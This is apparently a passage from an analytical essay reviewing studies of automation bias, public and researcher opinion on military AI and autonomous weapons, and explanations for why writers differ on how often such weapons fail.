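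*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with ten seconds or less for each picture. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, attributed either to a human analyst or to an algorithm, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the algorithm's suggestions, compared with 25 per cent for people with some knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge appears to produce the most trust, but the evidence about real experts is thin because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

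People who distrusted AI in general paid less attention to how thoroughly this algorithm had been tested. Those with more trust were much more likely to follow the algorithm when Horowitz and Kahn described its testing as extensive. Someone who is sure that computers understand nothing may likewise not ask for a weapon's test results. This attitude gives some protection against bad weapons, but it doesn't help people tell them from good ones. If anything, it would lead people to overrate failure.

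Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. On easier pictures where the algorithm was wrong, they estimate that cadets followed its advice 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences in background. The cadets also had a lower opinion of AI's accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while in the public sample those who agreed led by 27 points.

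After Kahn and colleagues controlled for attendance at West Point, a person's beliefs about AI did not predict whether he or she would accept bad advice. Military training or the academy's selection of students, rather than doubt about AI, may explain why the cadets accepted bad advice less often. The cadets were no better at using good advice, since both groups rejected correct suggestions in about 45 per cent of trials.

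Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air 655 as a real case of people rejecting a computer's correct answer, and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner. But the Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the case is more about people misreading altitude data than distrusting an algorithm.

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots*, asking about six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, although its average score fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. People who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of military AI overall, and each extra point on the benefits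 scale was associated with 0.45 of a point more support. This is the opposite of what one would expect if low expectations of AI made people relaxed about weapons, though believing that AI is beneficial is not quite the same as believing that it is capable.

People who saw AI as risky were also slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that some people may regard a dangerous technology as one their own country must have, but they can't confirm this with their data. If they are right, many members of the public reason as Marks does, and support for a weapon is poor evidence that somebody underrates its dangers.

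Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk that weapons would hit the wrong targets. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people responded similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This kind of experiment can show how opinion responds to a stated risk, but not what risk people would have assumed on their own. The political scientist Charli Carpenter raised a related objection in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), complaining that an earlier survey by Horowitz left out unwanted side effects and pushed people to think only about usefulness.

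Many machine-learning researchers strongly oppose work on these weapons. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 of them in autumn 2019, 17 per cent of those they contacted. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers' working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization took on such weapons. Consistent with this, *Adopting AI* (2023), a study of American opinion, found that people who knew AI well were more supportive than others of every autonomous application in the study except weapons.

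Knowing AI well may make people expect more failures, but these researchers could have other reasons, such as an objection to killing by machine or a distrust of armies. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56.

| Survey or experiment | Did it ask what machines can be or do? | Did it ask how often weapons fail? | Did it ask for an opinion on weapons? |
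|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Yes | No | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly, through a question on AI's accuracy | No, it measured reliance on advice | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | Partly, through the same question | No, it measured reliance on advice | No |
| Jungherr and colleagues | No, it asked about benefits and risks | No | Yes |
| Rosendorf and colleagues | No | No, the researchers supplied the risk | Yes |
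| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, on research into them |

None of these studies measures whether doubt about machines makes people underrate weapon failures. A direct test would ask the same people what machines can do and how often a particular weapon fails, then compare their failure estimates with a known figure. The Patriot would be a good choice. Researchers could ask how many of its 11 engagements in Iraq in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, and see whether people who call machines mere tools guess lower than others.

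### Other reasons why the writers differ

Military ties don't reliably make writers complacent about failure, since Parnas, Cummings and Hawley all had them and put failure at the centre of their arguments. Defence money is still an obvious possible influence on Marks. He was developing radar with Pentagon funding when he wrote the book. In 1988 he accepted a Navy grant connected with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that Parnas had criticised, while many of his colleagues at the University of Washington refused to take part.

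Marks and Parnas also judged the shield by different standards. Parnas asked whether it would stop missiles. Marks credits it with helping to end the Cold War by scaring the Soviet government into an arms race it could not afford, and for that purpose the software only had to worry Soviet leaders.

Campaigners have a reason to emphasize failure, and think tanks that oppose a ban have a reason to play it down. Sharkey and Russell have both campaigned for a ban, which might make their evidence look selective. But they give quite different reasons for it and don't share the same beliefs about machines. Sharkey expects the weapons to hit the wrong people, while Russell fears what they could do to the people their users choose.

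Religion may help explain why Marks states the limits of machines so firmly. It doesn't explain his policy, because the Vatican also believes in human uniqueness but wants autonomous weapons banned.

Nationality seems to matter little. Jungherr and colleagues found that only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Chinese respondents were more supportive than others in the four-country experiment, but a national average is weak evidence of one engineer's views.

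The hardest explanation to rule out is that people choose a policy and then adopt the beliefs about machines that suit it. Marks argues for building the weapons before he discusses what AI can't do, although that is also a normal way to organize a polemic. In Field's figures, people who wanted very advanced AI soon rated the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI at 3.4 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. The first group may trust the off switch because they want advanced AI, but the causation could also run the other way.

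An experiment could test whether people's policy preferences shape their beliefs about machine ability. *Adopting AI* cites a 2018 survey in which support for developing AI for warfare was 30 per cent, but 45 per cent if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Researchers could tell half of their participants that a rival is building autonomous drones, and then ask everyone how often their own country's drones would hit the wrong target. A rival's programme is no evidence about that error rate, so if the participants who were told about it gave lower estimates, their policy preference would be shaping their belief about the machine.
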